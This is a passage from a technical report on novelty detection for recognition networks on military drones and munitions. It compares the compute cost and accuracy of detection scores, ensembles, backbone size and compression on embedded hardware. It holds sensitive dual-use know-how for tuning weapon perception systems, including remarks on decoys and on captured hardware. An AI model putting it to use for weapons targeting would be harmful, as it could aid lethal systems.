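| Score | Work per image | Extra data stored at 32-bit | Share of a ResNet-18 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 44 comparisons | none | negligible |
| Maximum softmax or energy | under 200 simple operations | none | negligible |
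| ReAct or ASH with energy | 23,000 multiplications | almost none | 0.001% |
| Mahalanobis, one shared matrix | 285,000 multiplications | 1.1 MB | 0.02% |
| Mahalanobis, one matrix per class | 11.8 million multiplications | 47 MB | 0.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 25.6 million multiplications | 102 MB | 1.4% |

The last column uses about 1.8 billion multiplications for one ResNet-18 pass on an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

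ReAct and ASH need 512 × 45 multiplications because they run the last layer again on the altered features. The class label still comes from the original logits, so recognition accuracy doesn't change. For the Mahalanobis distance, the computer multiplies the features once by a 512 × 512 inverse covariance matrix, which it can compute before the flight, and then compares the result with 45 class averages. If each class had its own matrix, the computer would have to do the large multiplication 45 times.

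Nearest-neighbour search compares the image's 512 features with those of all 50,000 examples. This takes much less arithmetic than running the network, but the processor has to read 102 MB from memory. At the original Orin Nano's 68 GB/s, the read takes at least 1.5 ms, half of the roughly 3 ms that Scaleout's drone has left in each frame. Checking several objects during the same read would reduce the time per object, and keeping only 5,000 examples would cut the read to 0.15 ms.

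Sun and colleagues note that approximate search can find neighbours among billions of images in milliseconds. On a drone, even a few milliseconds would be too long, and a plain search through a smaller collection is probably better. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), which applies nearest-neighbour search to every location in a road scene, found that several ways of thinning the stored examples worked well as long as enough remained. Searching at every location takes far more computation. On an 80 × 80 grid with the numbers above, it would take 164 billion multiplications, equivalent to 91 ResNet-18 passes.

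For the scores that need less computation, the overhead depends much more on the software than on the arithmetic. Starting a separate routine on a GPU and moving its results to the CPU can take longer than calculating an energy score from 45 logits.

### From whole images to boxes

These counts are for a classifier that gives one answer per image. An object detector returns many boxes, and each needs its own novelty score. In the usual procedure, as Montoya and colleagues describe it, the detector proposes many boxes, discards those below a confidence threshold and merges overlapping ones. The software then calculates a novelty score for each remaining box from its logits or features.

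They tried this on several object detectors. On Faster R-CNN, an older design that processes each candidate region separately, they could run every post-hoc score in their study. On YOLOv8, the family that Scaleout uses, they could run only maximum softmax, energy and GEN, a variant of entropy calculated from the softmax outputs.

For a 640 × 640 image, YOLOv8 divides the scene into grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells and makes a prediction for each cell, 8,400 in all. It computes class scores directly from convolutions over these grids. Montoya and colleagues explain that the network has no set of features that belongs to one predicted object, and no final fully connected layer. Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours therefore have no obvious input, and ReAct and ASH have no such layer to rerun.

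Even the logit scores fit YOLOv8 imperfectly. YOLOv8 uses a sigmoid to give each class a separate score between 0 and 1, so the scores need not add up to one. In a test on photographs with several labels each, Hendrycks and colleagues report that applying a softmax to a network of this kind reduced the AUROC by 19.6% compared with the maximum logit. On YOLOv8, though, the maximum logit ranks boxes in the same order as the network's own confidence, so using it as a novelty score amounts to raising the confidence threshold.

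A system that sends each box to a separate classifier, like the one Sightline Intelligence describes, avoids these restrictions. The classifier has a last layer and a list of features for each object, so the system can compute every score in the table above. A classifier the size of ResNet-18 adds 1.8 billion multiplications per box.

PLUM, the method in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026), takes its features from further back in the object detector, at the output of the last backbone stage. This output is a coarse map of the scene with 2,048 values at each position. PLUM samples the map on a 7 × 7 grid inside the box, averages the 49 samples into one vector of 2,048 features and scales it to length 1. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, using one covariance matrix for all classes.

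PLUM's performance depends heavily on which layer it uses. On Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes, its average AUROC was 0.93 with the last backbone stage and 0.65 with the last hidden layer. Lee and colleagues argue that the later layers serve only to separate the known classes, so they can discard the details that distinguish an unknown object.

PLUM also corrects for the size of the box and for contact with the edge of the image, because both change the distance even for familiar objects. With one threshold for all boxes, set to flag 5% of familiar ones, the actual rate in driving scenes ranged from zero to 37% depending on the kind of box. PLUM sorts boxes into eight groups, by four size levels and by whether they touch the edge. It removes the remaining effect of size within each group and then ranks the new box against familiar boxes from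 that group:

rank = (1 + number of reference boxes at least as strange) / (number of reference boxes + 1)

A low rank means the object is probably novel. In one photograph, the object detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with 96% confidence, but the giraffe's rank was only 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse. With this correction, the false-alarm rates in the driving scenes ranged from 2.6% to 5.8%.

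The ranking needs enough familiar boxes in every group. One group in the driving data had only 68, so its lowest possible rank was 1/69, or 1.4%, and a 1% threshold could never flag anything in that group. The smallest size level matters most for a drone, because it covers every box smaller than about 112 × 112 pixels and would contain most distant vehicles. On PASCAL-VOC, detection was weakest for these small boxes.

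PLUM needs about 4.2 million multiplications per box and a 17 MB matrix, roughly 15 times what the 512-feature version needs but still very little compared with the network. Lee and colleagues used a desktop RTX 4090 and reported no running times. They calculated distances in double precision, which small GPUs handle slowly. They tested Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR but not YOLOv8. YOLOv8 also has a backbone, so the same pooling should be possible. It would take less computation in the smallest version, where the last stage has only 256 values per position, but it is not known whether those values hold enough detail.

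Part of PLUM's accuracy may come from the style of the photographs. To check, Lee and colleagues scored boxes that contained no object, which should give an AUROC of 0.5 if style has no effect. Three of the four tests came within 0.06 of that, but the fourth gave 0.735, so its scores partly reflected which collection an image came from. New terrain could therefore distort PLUM's scores, as new scenery did with the VAE detectors.

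### Telling unknown objects from background

An aerial object detector often draws boxes around patches of cloud or ground that contain no object, and a novelty score may flag these along with real unknown objects. The drone should respond to them differently, steering around an unknown aircraft but ignoring a cloud.

*Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection* (Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos, 2025) adds a very small network that sorts each box into known object, unknown object or background. Its inputs are the kinds of scores described above: the object detector's confidence and logits, their entropy, and the density of the box's features under a bell-shaped model of each class. One threshold on one score can divide boxes into only two groups, and two thresholds can separate the three kinds only if they fall in a fixed order along that score. The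 small network can learn, for example, that a low-confidence box is usually cloud if its densities follow one pattern and usually a drone if they follow another.

The addition slowed the object detector by about one frame per second on a data-centre GPU. It trains in under two minutes on an ordinary CPU, so a unit could adjust it in the field. However, the object detector itself needs special training that limits how far each layer can stretch differences between inputs, to make the feature densities more meaningful.

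The small network also has to be trained on examples of unknown objects, and these have to resemble those it will encounter in use. Loukovitis and colleagues tried three substitutes for such examples: objects from everyday photographs, another set of drone images, and artificial features. With each, the method separated known from unknown objects less well than an earlier method based on thresholds. This requirement may be the hardest to meet, because a military developer rarely has pictures of equipment an enemy has not yet revealed.

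### Objects that get no box

All of these methods score boxes, so an object without a box gets no score. Unknown objects are likely to go without a box, because an object detector is trained to find the known classes and treat everything else as background. Montoya and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN drew no box in 59% of the images in one part of the standard benchmark for novelty in object detection. Earlier papers had calculated their AUROC and FPR95 from the remaining 41%. A novelty detector could therefore have an excellent AUROC on that test while the system missed most of the unknown objects.

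A new benchmark also counts overlooked objects. When unknown objects resembled the known classes, such as a zebra for a network trained on horses, the methods flagged about 14% as unknown. For the least similar objects, logit scores and mixed methods flagged about 3%, and feature-based methods about 9%. Whole-image classifiers usually detect very different images more easily than similar ones. Object detectors show the opposite pattern because they often draw a box around something that looks like a known object and draw none around something that does not.

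The consequences of failing to detect something unfamiliar depend on the platform's task. If a munition does not detect an unfamiliar vehicle, it will not target it. But a military vehicle that does not detect an unfamiliar obstacle may hit it, and a drone that does not detect people next to its target will not warn the operator about them.

Montoya and colleagues suggest lowering the confidence threshold so that the detector produces more boxes to score for novelty. Some of the extra boxes will surround only background, though a method like that of Loukovitis and colleagues could remove them. No threshold helps if the network responds no more strongly to an object than to the grass around it.

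*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the whole image instead, to predict whether YOLOv8 has missed a person. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network that learned from unlabelled photographs. A small network converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers, and the monitor measures the angle between the two lists. The network is trained to make the angle small for images in which YOLOv8 found everyone and large for images in which it missed someone, so a large angle raises an alarm.

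The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor raised a false alarm on 5% of images in which YOLOv8 had missed no one. On ordinary photographs, YOLOv8 by itself found 64.3% of the people. In the images that the monitor accepted, it had found 84.5%. The monitor improves the percentage by rejecting images on which YOLOv8 performed poorly. It doesn't find the missed people or show where they are, and a drone that rejects a frame still has to select its next action.

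Three ordinary novelty detectors, including nearest neighbours, barely helped on the same photographs. They compared YOLOv8's features for the whole image with its features for images in which it had found everyone. On the images they accepted, YOLOv8's recall was 65.1% to 65.5%. Most of the people it missed were presumably small, partly hidden or in a crowd, which makes an image difficult but not unfamiliar.

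The advantage shrank under new conditions. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised recall from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across all six kinds of unusual image, the other five being art styles or objects such as sketches and tattoos, recall rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. These results contradict the claim in Zimmermann and colleagues' conclusion that recall reaches 85% on new kinds of image too. The weather images are the most relevant of the six to a military platform, and YOLOv8 still missed more than a quarter of the people in those the monitor accepted.

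The monitor also needs a lot of computation, because DINO has to run alongside YOLOv8. Zimmermann and colleagues used a version of DINO with 86 million weights, which take up 344 MB at 32-bit precision. It cuts each image into about 1,000 patches and applies nearly all of its weights to every patch, which takes roughly 90 billion multiplications, about the same as 50 ResNet-18 passes. The researchers acknowledge a significant overhead but did not measure the delay. They suggest compressing DINO or checking only some frames. On an Orin Nano where recognition already takes 30 of every 33 ms, the monitor could not check every frame.

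## How much reliability is lost by choosing a lightweight detector?

On public collections of small photographs, AUROC is about 0.03 to 0.04 lower with maximum softmax than with an ensemble, and a better single-pass score can recover some or all of that loss. A small backbone can cause a larger loss, and so can unfamiliar terrain or weather. These comparisons come from civilian images and from desktop or data-centre graphics cards. They indicate which losses are large, but not how often a detector on a weapon would fail.

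### Single-pass scores on aerial scenes

In their aerial-scene tests, Almansour and Tonguz tried single-pass scores on three classifiers. They trained them on one image collection, RESISC45, and tested them on two others, AID and UC Merced, which had the same kinds of scene but different places and image quality.

For the smallest network, ResNet-18, and the UC Merced scenes, they report:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Time per image |
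|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.724 | 83.0% | 0.25 ms |
| Maximum logit | 0.726 | 83.4% | 0.15 ms |
| ReAct | 0.732 | 83.9% | 0.69 ms |
| ASH | 0.713 | 84.5% | 0.99 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.773 | 85.4% | 3.71 ms |
| NCI, another score from the features | 0.726 | 88.0% | 0.67 ms |

Maximum softmax performs badly under either definition of FPR95. If familiar scenes are the positive class, it flags only 17% of shifted scenes when set to flag 5% of familiar ones. In a minute of video at 30 frames a second (1,800 frames), that means 90 false alarms over familiar ground, or 306 flags over new ground. If shifted scenes are the positive class, catching 95% of them means flagging 83% of familiar frames, or 1,494 false alarms a minute. In either case, a drone could not sensibly abort on a single flag.

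The Mahalanobis distance has the best AUROC but the second-worst FPR95, and it takes 25 times as long as the maximum logit. A developer who chose it for its AUROC would accept the longer runtime for an advantage that does not hold at the threshold used for FPR95.

The times were measured on a Tesla T4, a data-centre card, and exclude the backbone's forward pass. Even so, 3.71 ms is more than the roughly 3 ms that Scaleout's drone has left in each frame. Software overhead probably accounts for most of the 3.71 ms, because a T4 would do the few hundred thousand multiplications involved in microseconds. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports a similar result for ASH, which needs very little arithmetic but was among the methods that could increase inference time by orders of magnitude in tests on batches of 200 images.

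The low AUROC is also less serious than it looks, because it measures how well each score separates the two image collections rather than how well it identifies the network's mistakes. ResNet-18 still labelled 84.4% of the UC Merced scenes correctly, so a detector that flagged every scene would reject more than five correct labels for each wrong one. A useful detector would flag mainly the 15.6% that the network mislabelled.

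Almansour and Tonguz also tried statistical tests that compare a window of 16, 32 or 64 images with a reference set. These generally detected the shift more reliably than the single-image scores, and larger windows helped. The Cramér–von Mises test from the Alibi-Detect software library had a consistently high detection rate even with 16 images, while the Hellinger distance from the NannyML library missed most shifts in small windows.

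Windows help because they average scores over several images. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.724 means the two averages are 0.84 standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores of 16 independent images reduces the random variation by a factor of four, so the gap becomes 3.4 standard deviations and the AUROC rises to 0.99.

Successive video frames are far from independent, however, so 16 of them, collected in half a second, contain much less information than 16 separate scenes. A window filled with one wheat field could also differ from a varied reference set even if wheat fields were common in training. The reported detection rates cover only windows of shifted images, on which a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. Anyone planning to use the reported test would also need its false-alarm rate on familiar video.

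### Ensembles compared with single-pass scores

Almansour and Tonguz did not test an ensemble. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the predecessor of *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared one with single-pass scores using the same network design, ResNet-18. The near group of novel images consists of other small photographs of objects, and the far group of handwritten digits, clothing, textures and scenes. The table gives the AUROC:

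| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.869 | 0.896 | 0.801 | 0.776 |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 0.879 | 0.910 | 0.805 | 0.814 |
| Maximum logit | 0.861 | 0.888 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.905 | 0.928 | 0.799 | 0.822 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.873 | 0.904 | 0.801 | 0.794 |
| Ensemble | 0.906 | 0.932 | 0.827 | 0.807 |
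| One network trained with PixMix | 0.931 | 0.957 | 0.796 | 0.855 |

The ensemble scored 0.026 to 0.037 higher than maximum softmax, or about three more correctly ranked pairs per hundred. Nearest-neighbour search almost matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it beat the ensemble on the far group but scored 0.028 lower on the near group, which is the closer match to a new type of armoured vehicle.

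PixMix alters the training images to make them more varied. It adds nothing to the running time, and the network trained with it beat the ensemble in three of the four tests. A developer with little time to process each frame can therefore gain some reliability during training, when time and power are plentiful.

Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, and some of their results differed greatly from those in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which averaged three training runs. The energy score's AUROC on the near group for CIFAR-100 rose from 0.713 to 0.809, and the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC on the near group for CIFAR-10 rose from 0.665 to 0.842. Those changes are several times larger than the ensemble's advantage. However, that advantage is unlikely to be pure luck, because the ensemble beat maximum softmax in all ten of the comparisons that Yang and colleagues report for the two methods, including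 tests that split one collection into known and unknown classes.

Neither their table nor the main results of *OpenOOD v1.5* include an ensemble result for ImageNet, so the comparison rests on images of about 32 × 32 pixels. A distant vehicle is about that size in a drone's view, but it would be a blurred part of a larger scene, while a CIFAR photograph shows one centred object.

### Choosing the wrong single-pass score

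A poor choice among the cheap scores can cost far more than giving up the ensemble. These AUROC values come from *OpenOOD v1.5*:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
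| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the best of the six on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, where it scores 0.127 lower than maximum softmax on near novelty. The Mahalanobis distance, which did best on the aerial scenes, is barely better than chance on near novelty for ImageNet. The two halves of the table use different networks and different images, so the table doesn't show which difference causes the reversal. Maximum softmax is never far behind the best method on near novelty, though it never ranks first here, so it is a reasonable default for a developer who has no realistic novel images to test with.

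The choice of score matters just as much with an ensemble. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*, trained three different ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested the ensemble with several scores. The average AUROC was 0.917 with maximum softmax, 0.946 with energy and 0.989 with nearest neighbours. A platform that ran three passes and then used softmax would waste much of the extra computation.

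*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (Demirel, Fumero and Locatello, 2024) provides a comparison on ImageNet using a score called ORA, which is based on the angle between an image's features and the boundary at which the classifier would switch to another class. Angles from different networks are on the same scale, so an ensemble can add them. The paper's ensemble combines a standard ResNet-50, a second ResNet-50 trained differently, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

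With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the second ResNet-50 alone wrongly accepted 25.0% of novel ones, and the combination wrongly accepted 22.5%. Adding the other two networks, one of them much larger than a ResNet-50, therefore reduced these errors by a tenth.

The second ResNet-50 did well because it was trained with a contrastive loss. The standard ResNet-50 accepted about 44% of novel images when scored the same way. Changing the training method therefore improved the result by 19 percentage points without extra passes, while the ensemble added 2.5 points.

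Contrastive training could improve one detector but ruin another. The energy score accepted 98.5% of novel images on the contrastively trained network, up from 58.4% on the standard one.

### What dropout adds

Monte Carlo dropout gained at most 0.018 over maximum softmax in the CIFAR tests by Yang and colleagues. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax step, did better than dropout in all four columns and needs only one forward pass. Its advantage may be smaller in practice, because the researchers used novel images to choose the constant, and a military developer may not have such images.

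Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested dropout on many larger networks. They averaged the softmax outputs from 30 passes and used the entropy of the average as the novelty score. This detected novel classes better than maximum softmax, particularly when those classes were easy to detect.

They then tested whether the improvement came from the repeated passes or from the entropy formula. At most levels of difficulty, 30 dropout passes were only slightly better than the entropy of one ordinary pass, though a few networks did much better or much worse. On Scaleout's drone, the 30 passes would take an estimated 900 ms, while calculating the entropy from a single pass would take almost no time.

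Some networks, including the MobileNets family designed for phones, gained more from dropout when the novel classes were easy. Dropout would help an on-board network of this kind most on the objects that a score that needs little compute already handles best.

### When an ensemble may be worth more

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks images, so it doesn't reflect other benefits of an ensemble, such as more accurate classification. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the ensemble classified 80.5% of familiar CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.1% for a single network, which means it made about one-seventh fewer errors.

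The other benefit is confidence that better matches accuracy. Ensembles greatly improved this match in the motion-sensor tests by Qendro and colleagues. This matters for software such as Scaleout's, which gives more weight to confident detections. Temperature scaling, which was designed to correct overconfidence, might achieve part of the same effect, but it uses a single constant that lowers the confidence of right and wrong answers alike.

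Replacing a generative density model with a single-pass score probably loses no accuracy on images like these. *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves such models out because they have not been shown to work at ImageNet scale and are generally less competitive. The diffusion detector DUO reached an AUROC of 0.66 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. The single-pass maximum softmax score averages 0.803 across the near group for CIFAR-100, which includes CIFAR-10.

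The comparison favours classifiers because, unlike DUO, they learn from labels, but a recognition network on a weapon is also trained on labels. Deep SVDD, the network without a decoder that detected heavy rain in simulated driving, scored only 0.564 and 0.589 on the two CIFAR-10 groups in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The platform does give up an independent check of the whole frame, including objects that the recognition network has missed.

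### One larger network instead of several

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) argues that the benefits of an ensemble are real but not unique to ensembles. The researchers found that disagreement between an ensemble's members, by any measure they used, does not meaningfully improve its uncertainty estimates on novel data. They also found that this disagreement closely tracks how much a single larger network improves on a small one.

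The second claim is that an ensemble that classifies familiar images more accurately also does better on unfamiliar ones, but no better than its accuracy on familiar images would predict. If so, any other way of reaching the same accuracy should bring the same benefit.

The CIFAR-100 results above are consistent with this, since the ensemble improved both accuracy and novelty detection, but they can't confirm it because the table contains no larger single network of equal accuracy. *OpenOOD v1.5*, however, tested two vision transformers that correctly classify about 81% of familiar ImageNet photographs, compared with 76% for ResNet-50, and found no clear advantage in novelty detection. ReAct and ASH performed much worse on the transformers. The paper suggests that most post-hoc scores may suit the older convolutional designs better. If so, the extra accuracy was useful, but the scores didn't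 make use of it.

The two findings are compatible if a developer enlarges the existing network instead of switching to a different design. For a platform with some spare computing time, such as a vehicle, enlarging it looks like the better choice. The software doesn't have to match boxes between ensemble members, and a network with twice the arithmetic may take less than twice the time because small networks leave part of a GPU idle.

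The argument is less useful for a small drone. If recognition already takes 30 of every 33 ms, a network large enough to match an ensemble is as impractical as the ensemble. The argument does suggest that the drone's small network makes novelty detection less reliable, whichever novelty score is used.

### The cost of a small backbone

The aerial-scene tests show how easily a developer could overlook this cost. The table gives the accuracy of the three networks that Almansour and Tonguz trained for the UC Merced comparison:

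| Network | Familiar scenes | UC Merced scenes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.2% | 84.4% | 13.8 points |
| ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 88.2% | 10.3 points |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 98.8% | 91.5% | 7.4 points |

The networks are almost equally accurate on familiar scenes, so a developer with a tight power budget would pick ResNet-18, since the transformer needs roughly ten times the arithmetic. On the new scenes, however, ResNet-18 makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the transformer. Accuracy dropped less on the AID scenes for every network, but the networks ranked in the same order. A small network therefore leaves more errors for the novelty detector to catch.

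It may also make them harder to catch. Demirel and colleagues tested five scores on MobileNetV2, which needs about 0.3 billion multiplications per image, and on ResNet-50, which needs about 4 billion. The table gives the percentage of novel images that each score accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, averaged over four novel image sets:

| Score | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
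| Maximum softmax | 70.5% | 67.0% |
| Energy | 58.9% | 58.4% |
| fDBD, the distance to the class boundary | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| ORA, the angle to the class boundary | 50.7% | 43.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.9% | 54.0% |

The loss depends on which score is used to detect novelty. Energy performed almost equally well on both networks, but nearest-neighbour search missed 17 percentage points more of the novel images on the smaller one, MobileNetV2. There, it wrongly accepted only 14% of the textures as familiar, the best result of the five scores, but 93% of the Places scenes. MobileNetV2's features evidently distinguish textures from objects but not scenes from objects.

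A better novelty score can make up for a smaller network. MobileNetV2 with ORA missed fewer novel images than ResNet-50 with maximum softmax or energy, despite needing less than a tenth of the arithmetic, though it still missed half of them. ORA uses only the features, the last layer's weights and the average of the features from familiar images, so it should add little to the running time. Demirel and colleagues ran their experiments on an H100, a data-centre card, so their results reflect MobileNetV2's small size but not the limits of weaker hardware.

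Whether a larger network helped depended on the score. Moving from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, cut the share of novel images accepted as familiar from 67.0% to 63.5% with maximum softmax, but raised it from 58.4% to 78.7% with energy. The training data often mattered more than the design. With ORA, Swin, another transformer, accepted 51.6% of novel images, but only 35.1% when its training had begun with a much larger photo collection. A drone developer could also start from a network with broad earlier training and adapt it to vehicles, without adding computation in flight.

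The four image sets in these averages are mostly very unlike the objects in ImageNet. On two harder sets, where the novel classes resemble familiar ones, Demirel and colleagues found that every method did worse and none was clearly the best. ORA's lead on the small backbone might therefore shrink if the novel object were another type of tank.

### Familiar objects in new conditions

The tests of new classes leave out one of the most common situations in the field, a familiar vehicle in snow, smoke or poor light. *OpenOOD v1.5* covers it by also testing familiar classes in blurred or noisy pictures, in other styles such as drawings, and in a fresh sample of ordinary photographs.

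Most scores lost more than 0.10 AUROC on near novelty. Maximum softmax fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near novelty and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far novelty. This loss is about four times the ensemble's advantage in the CIFAR tests. The test didn't include an ensemble, which might lose less.

The drop overstates the harm when the detector is meant to warn of mistakes. ResNet-50 classified only 54% of the combined familiar images correctly, down from 76%, so many of the flags counted as false alarms in the test would have been for images that the model had misclassified.

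Changes to training again helped without adding computation in flight. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, raised accuracy on the combined images from 54.4% to 57.5%. With SHE, a score that compares an image's features with stored patterns for each class, AugMix raised the AUROC on near novelty from 0.612 to 0.697. It brought no clear benefit on far novelty. Developers could alter their training images to imitate expected conditions, such as haze, motion blur and artefacts from a compressed video link.

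### From photographs to military targets

None of these comparisons used military imagery, and none ran an ensemble beside a single-pass score on a fielded weapon or vehicle. The ranking of the scores that need little compute changes between CIFAR and ImageNet, which are both collections of ordinary colour photographs. It could easily change again for thermal or radar images, in which the same vehicle looks different. Two more general findings are safer to apply to military systems. The score has to suit the network, and a test on familiar images hides much of the reliability lost by using a small backbone.

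Most of the evidence also concerns classifiers, while many drones rely on object detectors. Montoya and colleagues compared single-pass scores on several object detectors but did not include ensembles. They also found that the standard test images for novel objects contained familiar ones, such as people and dining tables. The benchmark counted every detection in those images as a mistake, so it penalised a novelty detector for correctly accepting a person as familiar. This makes older AUROC figures for object detectors unreliable.

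A gain of 0.03 in AUROC would also make no difference for the many unknown objects that the detector never draws a box around. An ensemble of object detectors might find more of these objects than a single detector. That would be a stronger reason to use an ensemble than a better ranking of the boxes, but these tests do not measure it.

An enemy can also try to defeat the detector. *OpenOOD v1.5* cites research in which adversarial attacks, small deliberate changes to an image, easily compromised existing novelty detectors. Its own accuracy figures come from images not designed to deceive, so they are optimistic for a battlefield with decoys and camouflage.

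Scores that store data from the training images, including nearest neighbours and SHE, carry another risk if the drone is captured. *OpenOOD v1.5* warns that this data is open to privacy attacks, which extract information about the original images. If investigators could read a captured drone's computer, as they did with the Molniya, the stored features of 50,000 training images could reveal which vehicles the drone's developers had photographed, and so which ones it was likely to miss. Maximum softmax and energy store no such data, although investigators could still recover the recognition network's weights and class list.

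## What does compressing the network do to novelty detection?

Developers usually shrink a recognition network before installing it on board. They can store its numbers less precisely (quantisation), remove some of its weights (pruning) or train a smaller network to imitate it (distillation). This also changes the input to any novelty detector that uses the network's logits or features. In published tests, the effect on detection ranges from a modest improvement to a severe loss, sometimes in networks whose accuracy on familiar images had barely changed.

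### Quantisation

Networks normally use 32-bit numbers during training. Quantisation to 8 bits replaces each number with one of 256 integers, which cuts storage to about a quarter. The conversion uses a scale s and a zero point z, and a second formula turns the integer q back into an approximate value:

q = round(x / s + z), limited to the range −128 to 127

x̂ = (q − z) × s

Suppose one layer uses s = 0.05 and z = −88. A value of 5.02 becomes 12.4, which rounds to 12, and 12 converts back to 5.00. The largest integer, 127, converts back to 10.75, so any value above 10.75, such as 14, also comes back as 10.75.

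The software often chooses the scale and zero point by running a few hundred training images through the network and recording the range of values they produce. A novel image is more likely than a familiar one to produce values outside that range, which are then cut off at its limits. This resembles ReAct's cap on large features, so it might help the energy score. But it also moves the novel image's features closer to those of familiar images, which could cause a detector that measures distance to miss it.

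Rounding can have the opposite effect on the Mahalanobis distance, which divides each feature's difference from its average by how much that feature normally varies. With a step of 0.05, the rounding error is at most 0.025. That is small if the feature's standard deviation is 0.5, but if it is 0.01, the error can reach 2.5 standard deviations. Familiar images could then look novel until the developer recalculates the averages and covariances from the quantised network.

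Errors from many layers can also stretch or shrink the logits. If the logits 5, 1 and 0 shrank by 5%, the label would stay the same and the softmax confidence would fall only from 97.6% to 97.0%, but the energy would rise from −5.02 to −4.78. A detector with a threshold of −4.9 would then flag an image it used to accept.

A classifier tolerates such errors better because its label depends only on which output is largest. Feng and colleagues' three VAE detectors had to convert the integers back into means and variances before calculating a score. All three lost a little accuracy at 8 bits, more than classifiers usually do.

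Keeping more precision where the detector needs it can help. *EdgeZSAD* (2026) runs an anomaly detector on small accelerator boards. It stores the weights in 8 bits but the intermediate results in 16, which gives each result 65,536 possible values instead of 256. For some of those results, it also tries 25 ranges and keeps the one with the smallest rounding error.

Quantisation saves memory more reliably than time. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for a network that matches images to text, run on an RTX 3090 desktop card. An 8-bit version halved the memory but took 81.1 ms instead of 19.6 ms, because the software converted the weights back for every calculation. Rey and colleagues found that 8-bit YOLOv8n was 13% faster than the 16-bit version on an Orin Nano, where the software was better suited to the job.

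### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes the weights that contribute least, typically those closest to zero. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, which saves time only on a chip that can skip them. Structured pruning removes whole units or filters, so it reduces the work on any processor. It can also reduce the number of features. If 512 features become 400, the detector's stored 512 × 512 matrix no longer matches their number.

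In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student is normally trained only on familiar images, so it can match the teacher closely on those and still behave quite differently on novel ones. Its features also may not correspond to the teacher's, even if both networks have the same number, so the developer has to rebuild every stored average or example using the student's features.

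### Two VAE detectors on a Jetson Nano

Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, tested all three techniques on detectors for a miniature robot car with a Jetson Nano. The first detector was a VAE trained on images of model roads in low and medium light to flag bright light. On the car, it ran only the encoder and scored the latent variables that responded most to brightness. Its AUROC before compression was 0.852.

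They quantised the network in three ways. Dynamic quantisation recalculates the scale for intermediate results on every run, static quantisation fixes it beforehand using sample images, and quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training.

| 8-bit method | File size | Memory for one pass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 18.3 MB | 90.6 MB | 90 ms |
| Static | 17.8 MB | 40.5 MB | 56 ms |
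| Quantisation-aware training | 17.8 MB | 40.5 MB | 57 ms |

All three cut storage by a factor of about 3.7 from the original 67.4 MB. Even the fastest took longer than one 33 ms frame on this older module.

Of the three versions, the one made with dynamic quantisation had the lowest loss (the error that training minimises), but it was also the slowest. Quantisation-aware training gave the highest AUROC, above even the uncompressed detector's. Choosing by loss would therefore have missed the version that was best at detecting novelty.

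Pruning produced a more dangerous mismatch between loss and AUROC. AUROC fell sharply after about 50% of the network was removed, but the loss did not get worse until about 60% was gone. A developer who watched only the loss would have kept pruning after the detector had already deteriorated.

Part of the explanation is that the loss includes the decoder's reconstruction error, which the detector never uses. Also, if compression raises the scores of familiar and novel images equally, the loss gets worse but the AUROC stays the same.

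Bansal and colleagues distilled the VAE into a student network with one fewer fully connected layer, which cut the number of weights from about 17 million to 7 million. A second student also had one fewer convolution layer in its encoder, leaving 400,000 weights in a 1.6 MB file. It detected novelty less well than the first, so the convolution layer had evidently carried useful information.

They then combined the techniques in a search:

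1. Prune half the weights and find the layer with the largest share of zeros.
2. Remove that layer and train the smaller network as a student.
3. Repeat until the AUROC falls below the required level, then return to the last version that passed.
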